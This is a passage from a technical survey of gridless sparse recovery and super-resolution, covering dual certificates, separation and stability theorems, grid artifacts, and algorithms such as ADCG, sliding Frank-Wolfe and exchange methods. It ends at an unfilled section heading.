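Tang and colleagues give a version for Gaussian noise, stated in terms of the estimated frequencies. It requires n > 256 and the separation of 4/n. With high probability, the total weight at estimated frequencies more than 0.16/n from every true one is of order σk√(log n / n). The weights near each true frequency sum to the correct value, with an error of the same order, and every sufficiently strong tone has an estimated frequency within a constant times 1/n. The theorem does not establish whether a true frequency has one estimated frequency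 near it or a cluster of several.

### Counting them

Duval and Peyré (2013), in *Exact Support Recovery for Sparse Spikes Deconvolution*, give a condition under which the same kind of estimator recovers the correct number of spikes. They write the estimator for measures with real weights and denote the penalty by λ instead of τ.

A signal can have many dual certificates, and the *minimal-norm certificate* η is the one with the shortest coefficient vector. As λ tends to zero, the certificate of the noiseless penalized problem converges to η. Adding noise w moves that certificate's coefficient vector by at most ‖w‖/λ. If both λ and ‖w‖/λ are small, the certificate of the noisy problem is therefore close to η, and its first two derivatives are close to those of η.

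The condition, which Duval and Peyré call the Non Degenerate Source Condition, requires that

- |η| is below one everywhere except at the true spikes, and
- the second derivative of η is not zero at any of them.

An estimated spike can only sit where the noisy certificate has magnitude 1. The first part of the condition ensures that this happens only near true spikes. The second part ensures that the certificate is strictly curved there, so it reaches magnitude 1 at most once near each true spike. A convergence argument shows that the estimate has a spike near every true one. The estimate therefore has exactly as many spikes as the signal, and the errors in their positions and weights shrink in proportion to the noise.

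Exact recovery without noise does not imply this condition. Let f_c = 2, with a weight of 1 at 1/8 and a weight of −1 at −1/8, so that the spikes are exactly 1/(2f_c) apart. Their only certificate is sin(4πt), which also reaches 1 at −3/8 and −1 at 3/8. Without noise the minimization still returns the correct pair, since only one combination of the four atoms matches the data. With noise, the certificate of a solution with two spikes would have to be, to first order,

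sin(4πt) + c sin²(π(t − 1/8)) sin²(π(t + 1/8)),

where c is a real number that depends on the noise. If c is positive, this exceeds 1 at −3/8, and if c is negative, it falls below −1 at 3/8. For any fixed ratio of noise to λ, a third spike therefore appears once λ is small enough, unless c happens to be zero.

The condition is easy to check for a given set of spikes. One solves a linear system for the shortest coefficient vector whose polynomial has the right sign and zero slope at each spike, then checks whether the polynomial stays below one elsewhere. It is harder to know in advance which signals will pass, and Chi and Ferreira Da Costa describe that question as open. They do cite a theorem for Gaussian noise and weights of roughly equal magnitude. If the spikes are more than about 5/n apart, the estimate has the right number of spikes with high probability, and the position error of a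 spike with weight c is of order σ√(log n) / (|c| n^{3/2}).

Ferreira Da Costa and Chi settled the case of two spikes for long records. The count is stable under small noise if the spikes are more than γ/n apart, where γ depends on how the instrument weights the frequencies it passes:

| Instrument | γ |
|---|---|
| Passes all frequencies up to the cutoff equally | 1.132 |
| Circular low-pass filter | 1.253 |
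| Response falls linearly to zero at the cutoff | 1.449 |

Without noise, the filter makes no difference, because one can divide it out of the data. With noise, this division amplifies the errors at the frequencies that the filter attenuates most. The first value is only slightly above 1/n, the separation required to recover two spikes with arbitrary signs even without noise. In an example with 129 samples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, the estimator returned exactly two spikes when the true spikes were 1.2/n apart, but added two false ones when they were 1.1/n apart. Other spikes do not change the limit as long as they are well separated from the pair.

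Neither these counting results for two spikes nor those of Duval and Peyré quantify "small noise". Each guarantees that some noise level is low enough, and that level may be very low for a signal that barely satisfies the condition.

### What no method can avoid

Moitra (2014), in *Super-resolution, Extremal Functions and the Condition Number of Vandermonde Matrices*, asks what separation any method needs when the data contain noise. The answer depends on the condition number κ of the matrix whose columns are the atoms of the true spikes. For a matrix with m rows and spikes at least Δ apart, Moitra proves that

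κ² ≤ (m + 1/Δ − 1) / (m − 1/Δ − 1), provided that m > 1/Δ + 1.

With m = f_c = 100, a separation of 2/f_c gives κ ≤ 1.7 and a separation of 1.1/f_c gives κ ≤ 4.8. Above this threshold, a version of the matrix pencil method recovers positions and weights with an error that goes to zero as the noise does. The method is related to Prony's and finds the frequencies as generalized eigenvalues. It requires the number of spikes as an input. The threshold is lower than any separation known to guarantee recovery by the convex method for arbitrary phases.

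The nearly indistinguishable pairs of signals from the previous section appear at separations just below 1/f_c. Moitra shows that when the separation is (1 − ε)/f_c and each signal has k spikes, the difference between the two signals' measurements can shrink exponentially in εk. No estimator can then tell the signals apart unless the noise is smaller than this difference.

An explicit pair shows how this happens. Put 2k spikes in a row at a spacing of Δ/2, number them from 0 to 2k − 1, and give number j the weight

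C(2k − 1, j) / 2^{2k−2},

where C(2k − 1, j) is a binomial coefficient. The even-numbered spikes form one signal and the odd-numbered ones the other. Each signal has k positive spikes, a total weight of 1 and a separation of Δ. By the binomial theorem, their Fourier coefficients at frequency q differ by 2|sin(πqΔ/2)|^{2k−1}. For Δ up to 1/f_c, the largest difference at any measured frequency is therefore

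2 sin(πf_cΔ/2)^{2k−1}.

At Δ = 1/f_c the sine is 1 and the difference is 2 for every k. At smaller separations it falls with each additional spike:

| Spikes in each signal | Difference at Δ = 1/(2f_c) | Difference at Δ = 1/(4f_c) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.00035 |
| 10 | 0.0028 | 0.000000024 |

The two sets of data can become identical if noise changes each coefficient by half the difference between them. Turning one signal into the other requires moving its weight by Δ/2 on average, so confusing them causes a real error in position. Adding one spike to the cluster halves the tolerable noise at Δ = 1/(2f_c) and divides it by almost seven at Δ = 1/(4f_c). Adding spikes elsewhere on the circle has no such effect if they are far apart. Two close spikes can therefore often be recovered from good data, but recovering ten at the same spacing may require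 more precision than any instrument can provide.

### Positive spikes

All the weights in this pair are positive. Positivity removes the separation condition for noiseless data, but it doesn't make the difference between the two sets of data any larger. Chi and Ferreira Da Costa show another pair with positive weights, with a separation of 1.7/n, whose samples almost coincide and become harder to distinguish as n grows.

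Positivity does help with counting spikes. *A characterization of the Non-Degenerate Source Condition in Super-Resolution* (2017) considers positive spikes that all lie close to a single point. If that point satisfies a non-degeneracy condition, the number of estimated spikes is correct for small enough noise, however close together the spikes are. Spikes of opposite sign lack this guarantee because the estimator of Duval and Peyré never returns them less than 1/(2f_c) apart. The noise must still meet the limits in the table above.

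### Comparison with classical estimators

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the denoising error of the atomic norm method with that of MUSIC, the matrix pencil method and Cadzow's method, which cleans the data by alternately imposing a low rank and a Toeplitz structure on a matrix built from them. The signals had 64, 128 or 256 samples, with one tone for every 4, 8 or 16 samples and signal-to-noise ratios from −10 to 20 dB. After solving the program, the atomic norm method refitted the weights by least squares to undo the shrinkage. It had the lowest mean squared error over a wide range of noise levels, even though it had to estimate the noise level from the data and the other three methods were given the true number of tones.

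Chi and Ferreira Da Costa instead compared errors in the estimated spike positions. They took 101 samples of two spikes with opposite signs, at separations of 2/n, 1.75/n and 1.5/n, and averaged 200 trials at each of several signal-to-noise ratios, defined as ‖x‖²/(nσ²). The error of atomic norm denoising approached the Cramér–Rao bound at a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than the error of root-MUSIC or of Prony's method with Cadzow denoising. For two positive spikes, at separations of 1/n, 0.75/n and 0.5/n, atomic norm denoising again did better than both, and requiring positive weights improved it further.

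*Approximate Support Recovery of Atomic Line Spectral Estimation* (2016) reports a similar result for two frequencies, with an advantage over MUSIC that grew as the frequencies moved closer together.

The opposite spikes in the survey's test were all more than 1.132/n apart, so the test covers only separations at which the convex method's spike count is stable. For opposite spikes closer than 1/n, a classical method such as Prony's may be better if the data are clean enough.

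## From 2013: fine grids re-examined, and algorithms that move the atoms

The error bounds for noisy data apply to the exact gridless solution, but most practitioners compute the ℓ1 solution on a finite grid, as Duval and Peyré (2015) point out in *Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids*. How much this matters depends on whether they need the signal, rough positions or the correct number of atoms.

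### Convergence as the grid gets finer

*Sparse recovery over continuous dictionaries: just discretize* (Tang, Bhaskar and Recht, 2013) defends using a grid. According to Duval and Peyré, it proves that the gridded solutions approach the gridless one as the grid gets finer, and bounds how quickly they do so.

The gridded and gridless problems both minimize the squared misfit plus λ times the total mass, but the gridded problem allows fewer measures, so its minimum cannot be lower. Moving the weight in each grid cell of the gridless solution to the cell's left end does not increase the total mass, and it barely changes the signal because nearby atoms are nearly equal. The gridded minimum is therefore at most slightly higher, and the gap closes as the grid spacing goes to zero. Duval and Peyré show that the gridded solutions also converge to the gridless solution if it is unique.

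*Sparse Recovery Beyond Compressed Sensing* (2019) states, as a corollary of its gridless theorem, that without noise the same guarantee holds on any grid that contains the true parameters. If the true measure has the smallest mass of all measures that fit the data, it also has the smallest mass of those on the grid. The separation theorem therefore covers arbitrarily fine grids, including those whose coherence is almost 1.

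Convergence here is weak, meaning that the integral of any continuous function against the gridded solution approaches its integral against the gridless one. Two spikes of weight ½ at neighbouring grid points have almost the same integrals as one spike of weight 1 between them, so the gridded solutions can converge without ever having the right number of spikes.

### One spike becomes two

Solutions on a fine grid generally do not have the right number of spikes. Duval and Peyré showed in 2013 that at low noise a fine grid returns up to two spikes for each true one. Their 2015 paper shows that such pairs typically do appear, even if every true spike lies exactly on the grid.

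The dual certificate explains why. For the penalized problem, it is the residual's correlation with each atom, divided by λ. Near a positive spike, an atom can have a nonzero weight only where the certificate equals one. In the gridless problem, the certificate cannot exceed one anywhere, so it equals one only at its peak. On a grid, this bound applies only at the grid points. The certificate can therefore rise above one between two neighboring grid points and equal one at both, so both atoms can have nonzero weights.

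The case f_c = 2 has only five Fourier coefficients, so it is small enough to work out. This example places a weight of 1 at 60° and a weight of −1 at −60° on the circle, with noiseless data, atoms of length one and λ = 0.08. The solutions are symmetric, so the table lists only the positive spikes.

| Allowed positions | Positive spikes in the solution | Their weighted average position |
|---|---|---|
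| All | 0.93 at 58.7° | 58.7° |
| Every 5° | 0.72 at 60° and 0.21 at 55° | 58.9° |
| Every 1° | 0.64 at 59° and 0.29 at 58° | 58.7° |

The penalty shrinks the weight and shifts the position inwards by 1.3°. Without a grid, the spike can move there. Duval and Peyré (2014) note in *Discrete vs. Continuous Sparse Regularization* that a fixed grid rules out such small movements, so the solution approximates the shift by splitting the weight between two neighbouring grid points. On the 5° grid, the certificate is 0.71 sin θ + 0.45 sin 2θ, which equals 1 at both 55° and 60° and reaches 1.002 between them.

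Reducing λ makes the extra spike smaller but does not remove it. If only the atoms at ±60° were active, the certificate would be 0.577 (sin θ + sin 2θ) for every λ. This curve slopes at 60°, and for any grid step up to 12° it exceeds 1 at the next grid point inwards, so the atom there must also be active.

Duval and Peyré give a formula for the side on which the neighbour appears, which depends on the positions and signs of the true spikes but not on the grid. The theorem requires the shift in the formula to be nonzero, which excludes a single isolated spike with a symmetric kernel. It also requires λ to shrink in proportion to the grid step. In the example, the pair includes the true position for λ up to 0.28 on the 5° grid, but only up to 0.054 on the 1° grid. At λ = 0.08, the finer grid's pair has moved to 58° and 59°.

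The individual weights within a pair are unreliable because their error bound is inversely proportional to the grid step. The pair's total weight and average position are much more stable, as the table shows, so merging each pair is a natural fix. (Pairs of active features in a sparse autoencoder could be read the same way, though its encoder does not solve this sparse recovery problem.) Tang, Bhaskar and Recht merged each cluster at its centre of mass. Boyd, Schiebinger and Recht (2015), in *The Alternating Descent Conditional Gradient Method for Sparse Inverse Problems*, argue that this step is hard to analyse and works poorly when the sources are dense.

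### Continuous basis pursuit on a very fine grid

Continuous basis pursuit also produces the pairs on a sufficiently fine grid, even though it lets each atom move within its grid cell.

For grid step h, its constraints allow exactly the nonnegative combinations of the vectors a(θ_j) + (h/2)a′(θ_j) and a(θ_j) − (h/2)a′(θ_j), which are the two ends of a tangent segment. The method is therefore a gridded ℓ1 problem with two atoms per grid point. A spike strictly inside a cell needs both ends of one segment to be active, and this happens only if the certificate η equals 1 at the grid point and has zero slope there. A Taylor expansion then gives the constraint values at the nearest ends of the two neighbouring segments:

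1 − h³η‴/12 on the right, and 1 + h³η‴/12 on the left.

Unless the third derivative η‴ is zero, one of these values exceeds 1, which is not allowed. Duval and Peyré instead typically find a pair of spikes in adjacent cells, both at the right end of their cells or both at the left end.

The excess is proportional to h³, so it is tiny on a moderate grid. The low-noise theorem for this method accordingly requires λ to shrink like h³, whereas the theorem for ordinary ℓ1 minimization requires it to shrink only like h. *Sparse Spikes Super-resolution on Thin Grids II* reaches the compatible conclusion that continuous basis pursuit can locate spikes more finely than the grid, but generally fails to do so when the grid is too fine. It is therefore best used on a fairly coarse grid, and refining that grid can make the recovered number of spikes less accurate.

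### Why not always the semidefinite program?

For tones, the semidefinite program avoids the pairs by solving the gridless problem exactly. But Duval and Peyré remark that its solvers do not scale well with the number of frequencies. A microscope image of 64 × 64 pixels has 4,096 measurements, and a square matrix with one row per measurement would have nearly 17 million entries, far too many for a general interior-point solver.

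The Toeplitz program does not cover blurred spots recorded by pixels either. Boyd and colleagues add that even if one could minimize the atomic norm for such spots, this would return the denoised signal x, and recovering the atoms from x can be hard.

### Adding an atom, then moving all of them

Boyd and colleagues work with the parameters directly. Their *alternating descent conditional gradient* method (ADCG) minimizes a convex loss, such as the squared misfit, over sums of atoms with nonnegative weights whose total is at most τ. (It extends to weights of either sign.) For the squared misfit, one round runs as follows:

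1. Compute the residual, which is the data minus the current sum of atoms.
2. Search all θ for the atom that correlates most strongly with the residual, and add it.
3. Refit all the weights. This is a convex problem with one unknown per atom.
4. Remove the atoms whose weight has become zero.
5. Hold the weights fixed and move every θ by gradient descent to reduce the misfit.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until they bring little improvement, then start a new round.

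Without step 5, the algorithm is a version of the *conditional gradient* method, also known as Frank–Wolfe. In each round, this method minimizes a linear approximation of the loss over all allowed measures. A linear function of a measure is smallest when all the mass sits at the best single point, so each round adds just one atom.

An example with two close sources shows why moving the atoms helps. Let a Gaussian blur have standard deviation 1, put sources of weight 1 at −1 and 1, and let τ be large enough not to matter. The atom that correlates best with the blurred sum is at 0, between the sources, and its best weight is 1.56. The atom that best matches the remaining residual is at about 2.1 or −2.1, about twice as far from 0 as the true sources. Without moves, the method can correct these positions only by adding more atoms and removing old ones. Boyd and colleagues show the same pattern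 in a simulated image, where the method first places a source in the middle and then places others too far to the left and right.

Gradient descent instead moves the atoms from 0 and 2.1 to −1 and 1, and in this example it cannot get stuck. At a stationary point with two active atoms, the residual's correlation with a(θ) would be zero with zero slope at both atoms, which counts as four zeros. But this correlation is a combination of four Gaussians of equal width, which has at most three zeros unless it vanishes everywhere. Neither atom can disappear on the way, because the misfit is already lower than any single atom could make it.

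No such argument is available for most atoms, and the general guarantee does not need one. After k rounds, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most

2C(1 + ζ)/(k + 2),

where C measures how strongly the loss curves over the allowed set and ζ how inexact the search in step 2 is. The proof works for any update that is at least as good as the plain conditional gradient step, and moves that only reduce the loss satisfy this. A poor local descent can thus waste time without spoiling the convergence.

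The bound covers the loss but not the atoms' positions, and it is the same whether or not the algorithm moves them. Boyd and colleagues concede that it does not explain why ADCG did so much better in their experiments.

Step 2 still requires a search over the whole parameter range. In one or two dimensions, a coarse grid followed by local optimization is enough, and the grid spacing does not limit the final accuracy. In higher dimensions, the search depends on the structure of the atoms. In one of their applications, they model a machine's response with atoms that have six parameters. The response is linear in four of these, so they put only the other two on a grid and solve for the four directly.

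### Exact convergence in finitely many rounds

*The Sliding Frank-Wolfe Algorithm and its Application to Super-Resolution Microscopy* (2018) treats the version with a penalty λ on the total mass. Its algorithm also adds one atom per round and refits the weights, but its descent step changes the weights and positions together.

This method has a stronger guarantee. If the penalized problem has a unique solution made of finitely many spikes, and its certificate is non-degenerate, the algorithm reaches that solution exactly after a finite number of rounds. Non-degenerate means much the same here as in Duval and Peyré's counting theorem. As the algorithm proceeds, its certificate converges to that of the solution and eventually identifies the neighbourhoods of the solution's spikes. The descent can then reach the exact solution.

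The theorem guarantees convergence in finitely many rounds, not finitely many gradient steps, and each round includes a descent that in practice stops at some tolerance. Without uniqueness and non-degeneracy, the sequence of measures still has an accumulation point that solves the problem, but the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach it in finitely many rounds.

### A benchmark with 81,049 sources

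Boyd and colleagues tested ADCG on a public microscopy dataset of 12,000 simulated images with 81,049 point sources, or about seven per image. Each image is 6,400 nanometres across, with pixels about 100 nanometres wide. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of reported sources that are real with the share of real sources that ADCG found. They computed it for a range of distances within which an estimate counts as a match.

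ADCG clearly beat two programs from the microscopy community, quickPALM and a centre-of-Gaussians method. It matched ℓ1 minimization on a grid followed by merging clusters, and the grid method does not work without the merging. ADCG also outperformed a plain conditional gradient method and one that made a single pass of gradient descent per round.

ADCG processed all the images in well under an hour on a rented server, or less than 0.3 seconds per image. Boyd and colleagues call this significantly faster than the gridded method but give no detailed timings. The benchmark therefore supports an advantage in speed and simplicity over a well-processed grid more than an advantage in accuracy.

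It is also not quite a test of the convex problem. Each image would have needed its own mass limit τ, so they set τ high and stopped adding sources when another one reduced the misfit by less than a threshold. The threshold, not τ, therefore determined how many sources the method reported.

### Letting the certificate refine the grid

One can also keep the convex ℓ1 problem and add grid points only where they are needed, as *exchange algorithms* do. They use the dual problem, which has a constraint |Q(θ)| ≤ 1 for each value of θ. They enforce the constraint on a finite set of points, solve the ℓ1 problem on that set, search for values of θ where |Q(θ)| exceeds one, add these to the set, and repeat.

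In the example with spikes at ±60°, the certificate for the solution on the 5° grid peaks just above one, at 57.5°. Adding 57.5° and its mirror image to the grid gives weights of 0.51 at 57.5° and 0.41 at 60°, and the new peak is at 58.7°. Adding 58.7° and its mirror image gives a single positive spike, at 58.7° with a weight of 0.93, less than 0.1° from the gridless position. The full 1° grid, with 360 points, did not achieve this result, which required adding only four points to the 5° grid.

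An exchange algorithm searches the whole range in every round, whereas the refinement by Malioutov and colleagues searched only around earlier peaks. If a missing source pushes the certificate above one somewhere and the search finds that location, the algorithm adds a point there.

*On the linear convergence rates of exchange and continuous methods* (2019) proves convergence rates for exchange algorithms. The rates depend on the regularity of the data-fitting term and on a non-degenerate certificate at the solution. The paper also shows that gradient methods that vary the weights and positions of a discrete measure converge linearly, meaning each step multiplies the error by a fixed factor below one. These methods need a good starting point, so the paper alternates exchange steps, which find the right neighbourhoods from any start, with gradient steps, which then converge quickly within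 them. In practice this is similar to ADCG and sliding Frank–Wolfe, although those methods add only one atom per round.

### Many particles from the start

*Sparse Optimization on Measures with Over-parameterized Gradient Descent* (2019) avoids searching for new atoms by starting with many more than the signal is expected to contain, spread over the parameter range. It treats each atom as a particle with a weight and a position, and runs gradient descent on all the particles together. To allow weights of either sign, it uses two copies of the parameter range, one for positive particles and one for negative particles.

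The problem is not convex in the positions, but the extra particles help overcome this. If the particles cover the range well, some start near each spike of the solution. Their weights can grow while the others shrink, and their positions need only small corrections. The proof treats the early phase as a slightly perturbed form of mirror descent, a gradient method that here acts on the distribution of weight, and uses a local analysis near the solution.

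If the solution is sparse and non-degenerate, the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε grows only as log(1/ε). Going from three correct digits to six then roughly doubles the number of steps, whereas the bound for ADCG allows a thousandfold increase.

The drawback is the number of particles needed at the start. Covering a d-dimensional range at spacing h takes about 1/h^d particles, so a hundred per axis means a million in three dimensions. Unlike the spacing of a fixed grid, however, the initial spacing doesn't have to match the desired accuracy.

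### Direct fitting and where it starts

If the number of spikes k is known, one can drop the penalty and minimize the misfit

‖y − Σ c_j a(θ_j)‖²

over k weights and k positions. This avoids a limit that all the convex methods share. ADCG, exchange algorithms and particle descent compute the gridless convex solution, so for the close opposite pair in the f_c = 2 example they would all tend towards the wrong four spikes. In the direct problem with k = 2, the true pair is the only global minimum, since it alone has zero misfit.

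The difficulty is reaching that minimum. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which descent leads to it. For one tone and large n, the correlation kernel gives the basin exactly. At a distance δ from the true frequency, the best weight leaves a fraction 1 − |K(δ)|² of the energy unexplained. This fraction increases with distance up to 1/n, so descent succeeds from any closer start. From slightly farther away, descent ends at a local minimum at 1.43/n, where the atom explains less than 5 per cent of the energy. The natural grid always has a point within 1/(2n) of the tone, so it provides a safe start.

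When there are several spikes, the side lobes and weights of the others distort the basin around each one. Traonmilin and Aujol (2018), in *The basins of attraction of the global minimizers*, derive an explicit basin for this case and show that the problem becomes easier as the number of measurements grows. Taking more samples within a record of fixed length leaves the width of the main peak roughly unchanged and reduces the accidental correlations away from it, which makes a start at a given distance safer. For the single tone, the basin narrows as n increases because the record also gets longer, which makes the kernel narrower.

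Initialization also affects the running time. Bénard, Traonmilin and Aujol note that methods such as sliding Frank–Wolfe repeat a descent on all parameters after adding each spike, which is slow when there are many spikes. With 1,000 spikes in three dimensions, the last descent adjusts 4,000 parameters, and the 999 before it adjust 2,000 on average. Starting with too many spikes and running a single projected gradient descent avoids this repetition. Earlier work found this approach faster in two dimensions when a grid was used to choose the initial spikes. Bénard and colleagues choose them with a greedy method instead and report faster results in three dimensions.

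### Choosing a method

A fixed grid remains sensible when θ has one or two dimensions, the atoms are well separated, and an error of about one grid step is acceptable. It also suffices when only the denoised signal matters, since Duval and Peyré cite a proof that the gridded solution predicts the signal about as well as the gridless one. The grid's advantage is that it keeps the whole computation convex. Guillemet, Fageot and Unser (2025) still choose a dense regular grid for fitting splines, because estimating the knot positions is a difficult nonconvex problem. Merging neighbouring atoms on such a grid before counting them gives a more accurate count.

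Using the certificate to refine a grid suits problems that need more precise positions than a uniform grid can practically provide. This approach needs a reliable way to find where the certificate exceeds one, but it does not require descent on the positions.

Moving the atoms is the better choice when both the number of atoms and their exact parameters matter and a(θ) has a usable derivative. It is also the practical choice when θ has too many dimensions for a uniform grid, provided that the atoms' structure makes it feasible to search for a new one. But it can be slower than other methods. In Boyd and colleagues' tests on two standard datasets for identifying a machine's dynamics, ADCG matched the accuracy of spectral methods but took about an hour, while the spectral methods took less than a minute.

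## From 2015: continuous dictionaries other than sinusoids

The algorithms that move atoms work for any smooth curve a(θ), but most separation theorems concern tones and measure distance in units of 1/f_c. A blurred spot or a decaying exponential has no cutoff frequency. The decay rate of the correlation kernel K(θ, θ′), the inner product of the normalized atoms at θ and θ′, sets the distance scale instead.

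### Decay instead of a cutoff

The simplest case is a pulse of known shape that occurs at several unknown times. Bendory, Dekel and Feuer (2015), in *Unified Convex Optimization Approach to Super-Resolution Based on Localized Kernels*, assume that the whole signal is available:

y(t) = Σ c_j G((t − θ_j)/σ),

where G is the shape of the pulse and σ its width. They call G admissible if

- it is symmetric and has three continuous derivatives,
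- G and these derivatives are at most a constant times 1/(1 + t²) in magnitude, and
- G is positive and strictly curved downwards on some interval around t = 0, and lower outside that interval than at its ends.

For an admissible pulse, minimizing the total weight recovers pulses of either sign if they are at least νσ apart, where the constant ν depends on the shape of the pulse but not on the number of pulses. The separation that guarantees recovery therefore scales with σ, as it scales with 1/f_c for tones.

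The certificate is again a sum of copies of the kernel and its derivative, one pair for each pulse. The kernel's downward curvature gives the certificate a peak at each pulse. Decay as 1/t² limits what distant pulses add, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, while the corresponding sum for 1/t decay, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. A Gaussian pulse meets all three conditions. The pulse e^{−|t|} fails because of its kink, and sin(πt)/(πt) fails because its tails decay only as 1/t.

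This certificate can use the pulse itself because y is known at every t. With finitely many samples, the natural building blocks are the sampled atoms and their derivatives, and their inner products with a(θ) are values of the correlation kernel and its derivatives. *Sparse Recovery Beyond Compressed Sensing* covers this case for real atoms with one parameter. The samples may be irregular, and K need not depend only on the difference θ − θ′. The theorem places conditions on the kernel around each true parameter θ:

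| Position of η | Condition on K(θ, η) |
|---|---|
| Within a distance N of θ | Its second derivative in η is at most −γ_0, with γ_0 > 0 |
| Farther than N | Its magnitude is at most γ_2, with γ_2 < 1 |
| Farther than D | Its magnitude is at most C e^{−(\|η−θ\|−D)/σ} |

Here σ is the decay length of the kernel. Similar bounds apply to several derivatives of K, because the certificate has to be flat at each true parameter. Under these conditions, minimizing the total weight recovers the true parameters and weights exactly if any two parameters are more than

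2D + Δσ

apart, where Δ is an explicit function of the constants in the bounds. Near θ the correlation may be arbitrarily close to one.

Because the theorem is so general, the separation it requires is larger than necessary. For densely sampled Gaussian spots with standard deviation 1, it requires a separation of about 6.6, whereas an earlier proof specific to such spots requires only about 3. Two spots have a correlation of 0.11 at a distance of 3 and 0.00002 at 6.6. Part of the gap arises because the general proof bounds a Gaussian tail by an exponential one.

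The kernel also depends on where the samples are. If all of them lie to the right of a Gaussian source, moving the source further left hardly changes the normalized data, and the conditions can fail. If the samples are too sparse, the kernel is nearly flat at its peak. Irregularly spaced samples generally work as long as some lie close to each source.

A second version of the theorem lets the decay length vary along θ. Heat sources in a rod are an example, since the temperature profiles of neighbouring sources resemble each other more where the rod conducts heat well. The theorem orders the parameters and requires, for every pair,

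(|θ_i − θ_j| − D_i − D_j) / max(σ_i, σ_j) > |i − j| Δ.

If D = 0 and Δ = 6.6, two neighbouring sources with decay length 1 must be 6.6 apart, but a source with decay length 3 must be 19.8 from its nearest neighbours. The factor |i − j| prevents a broad kernel from overlapping many narrow ones. The paper also states that its certificate implies stability at low noise, but omits the proof.

### Arc length

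Both theorems measure distance in θ, and θ is only a label. Consider decaying exponentials e^{−θt}, observed for all t ≥ 0. Their normalized kernel is

K(θ, θ′) = 2√(θθ′) / (θ + θ′).

Decay curves with rates of 1 and 2 per second have a correlation of 0.94, and those with rates of 101 and 102 have a correlation of 0.99999, although the rates differ by 1 in both cases. Labelling the same curves by their lifetimes 1/θ changes the distances between parameters, but not the set of atoms, the atomic norm or the solution of the minimization. A separation condition should therefore not depend on the label.

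Bendory and colleagues had already found an example of this. When the data are the projection of a signal on [−1, 1] onto polynomials of degree N, the right distance between t and t′ is |arccos t − arccos t′|. A distance of 0.1 on this scale is a gap in t of about 0.1 in the middle of the interval but only 0.005 at its ends.

Poon, Keriven and Peyré (2018), in *Support Localization and the Fisher Metric for off-the-grid Sparse Regularization*, derive such a distance from the kernel for any smooth family. With one parameter and real atoms of length one, they start from

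g(θ) = ∂²K(θ, θ′)/∂θ∂θ′ at θ′ = θ.

Since K(θ, θ′) = ⟨a(θ), a(θ′)⟩, this is ‖a′(θ)‖², the squared speed at which the atom moves as θ changes. The distance is the integral of the speed,

d(θ_1, θ_2) = ∫ ‖a′(θ)‖ dθ, from θ_1 to θ_2,

which is the arc length of the curve between the two atoms. If one substitutes θ = h(s), the speed gains a factor |h′(s)| and dθ turns into h′(s) ds, so the length stays the same. With several parameters, g becomes the matrix of inner products of the partial derivatives, and the distance is the length of the shortest path.

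This is the *Fisher metric* of statistics, up to a constant factor. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter, and here it is large where a small change in θ moves the atom far.

The table gives the arc length for four families, with the samples of a tone counted from the middle. The last column gives the distance at which the correlation first falls to 0.1.

| Atoms | Arc length between θ and θ′ | Correlation falls to 0.1 at |
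|---|---|---|
| Tones with cutoff f_c | 3.63 f_c \|θ − θ′\| | 0.45/f_c, arc length 1.6 |
| Gaussian spots of standard deviation σ | 0.71 \|θ − θ′\|/σ | 3.0σ, arc length 2.1 |
| Decaying exponentials | ½ \|log(θ/θ′)\| | a ratio of 400, arc length 3.0 |
| Circle u cos θ + v sin θ | \|θ − θ′\| in radians | 84°, arc length 1.5 |

For exponentials the kernel is exactly 1/cosh(d), so it decays exponentially in arc length, as the earlier theorem requires. Mixtures of exponentials are so hard to separate because two decay rates must differ by a factor of 400 before their atoms are as distinct as two Gaussian spots three standard deviations apart (last column).

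Arc length measures the separation between atoms along the curve, but the correlation between atoms does not necessarily decay as that separation grows, because the curve can come back. On a circle, the atoms at 0° and 180° are 3.1 apart in arc length, yet they are the same vector with opposite signs.

### Recovery from random measurements

Poon and colleagues prove their theorem for random measurements. Each measurement uses a setting ω_k, such as a frequency or a time, drawn from a fixed distribution, and records Σ c_j φ_{ω_k}(θ_j) plus noise. The kernel K is the average of φ_ω(θ)φ_ω(θ′) over ω, with one factor conjugated if the functions are complex, so it describes the limit of infinitely many measurements. Again K must curve downwards near θ′ = θ and stay clearly below one elsewhere. K and its derivatives must also be smaller than a constant divided by s wherever the arc length between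 θ and θ′ is more than a quarter of the minimum separation Δ.

Suppose that s atoms are at least Δ apart in arc length. Up to logarithmic factors, the required number of measurements m is proportional to

- s, if the signs of the weights are random, or
- s^{3/2}, if the signs are arbitrary.

With high probability, the penalized problem then has a unique solution with exactly s atoms, provided that the noise w and the penalty λ are at most of order 1/s and w is small compared with λ. The combined error in weights and positions is at most of order √s (λ + ‖w‖)/min|c_j|. For a hundred atoms, allowing arbitrary signs requires ten times as many measurements. Poon and colleagues suspect that the random signs are needed only for their proof.

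*The geometry of off-the-grid compressed sensing* (2018) shows that m proportional to s, up to logarithmic factors, is enough without random signs. Its proof splits the measurements into blocks. The first block yields a rough certificate, and each later block corrects the remaining error, which shrinks geometrically. The minimal-norm certificate determines how many atoms the noisy solution has, and this construction generally produces a different one. The theorem therefore guarantees that the estimate is close to the truth, meaning that little weight has to move far to turn one into the other, but not that it has the right number of atoms.

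In these theorems the required separation grows slowly with s, the number of atoms. It is proportional to √(log s) for Gaussian kernels, to log s for exponentials and to the fourth root of s for Fourier measurements. The separation in the theorems for tones does not grow with s, but those theorems concern one or two dimensions, where an atom has few close neighbours. On a cubic grid in ten dimensions each point has 59,048 immediate neighbours, and a bound that allowed for interference from all of them would require a very large separation. These theorems avoid this by tying the separation to the actual number of atoms.

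One application is finding the centres of Gaussian clusters. The data are n points drawn from a mixture of s clusters with a known common shape, and the atoms are the possible centres. The measurements are averages of e^{iω·z} over the data points z, for random vectors ω. Poon and colleagues show that the convex program returns exactly s clusters if n is large enough, and the required n grows polynomially with s and the dimension. Likelihood methods, by contrast, usually require the number of clusters in advance.

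The range of ω determines how far apart the centres must be. According to *The geometry of off-the-grid compressed sensing*, a wide range in d dimensions can separate centres about √(log(sd)) apart, but the required number of data points grows exponentially with d. With a narrow range, that number grows only in proportion to d, but the centres must be about √(d log(sd)) apart.

### Rates under ordinary noise

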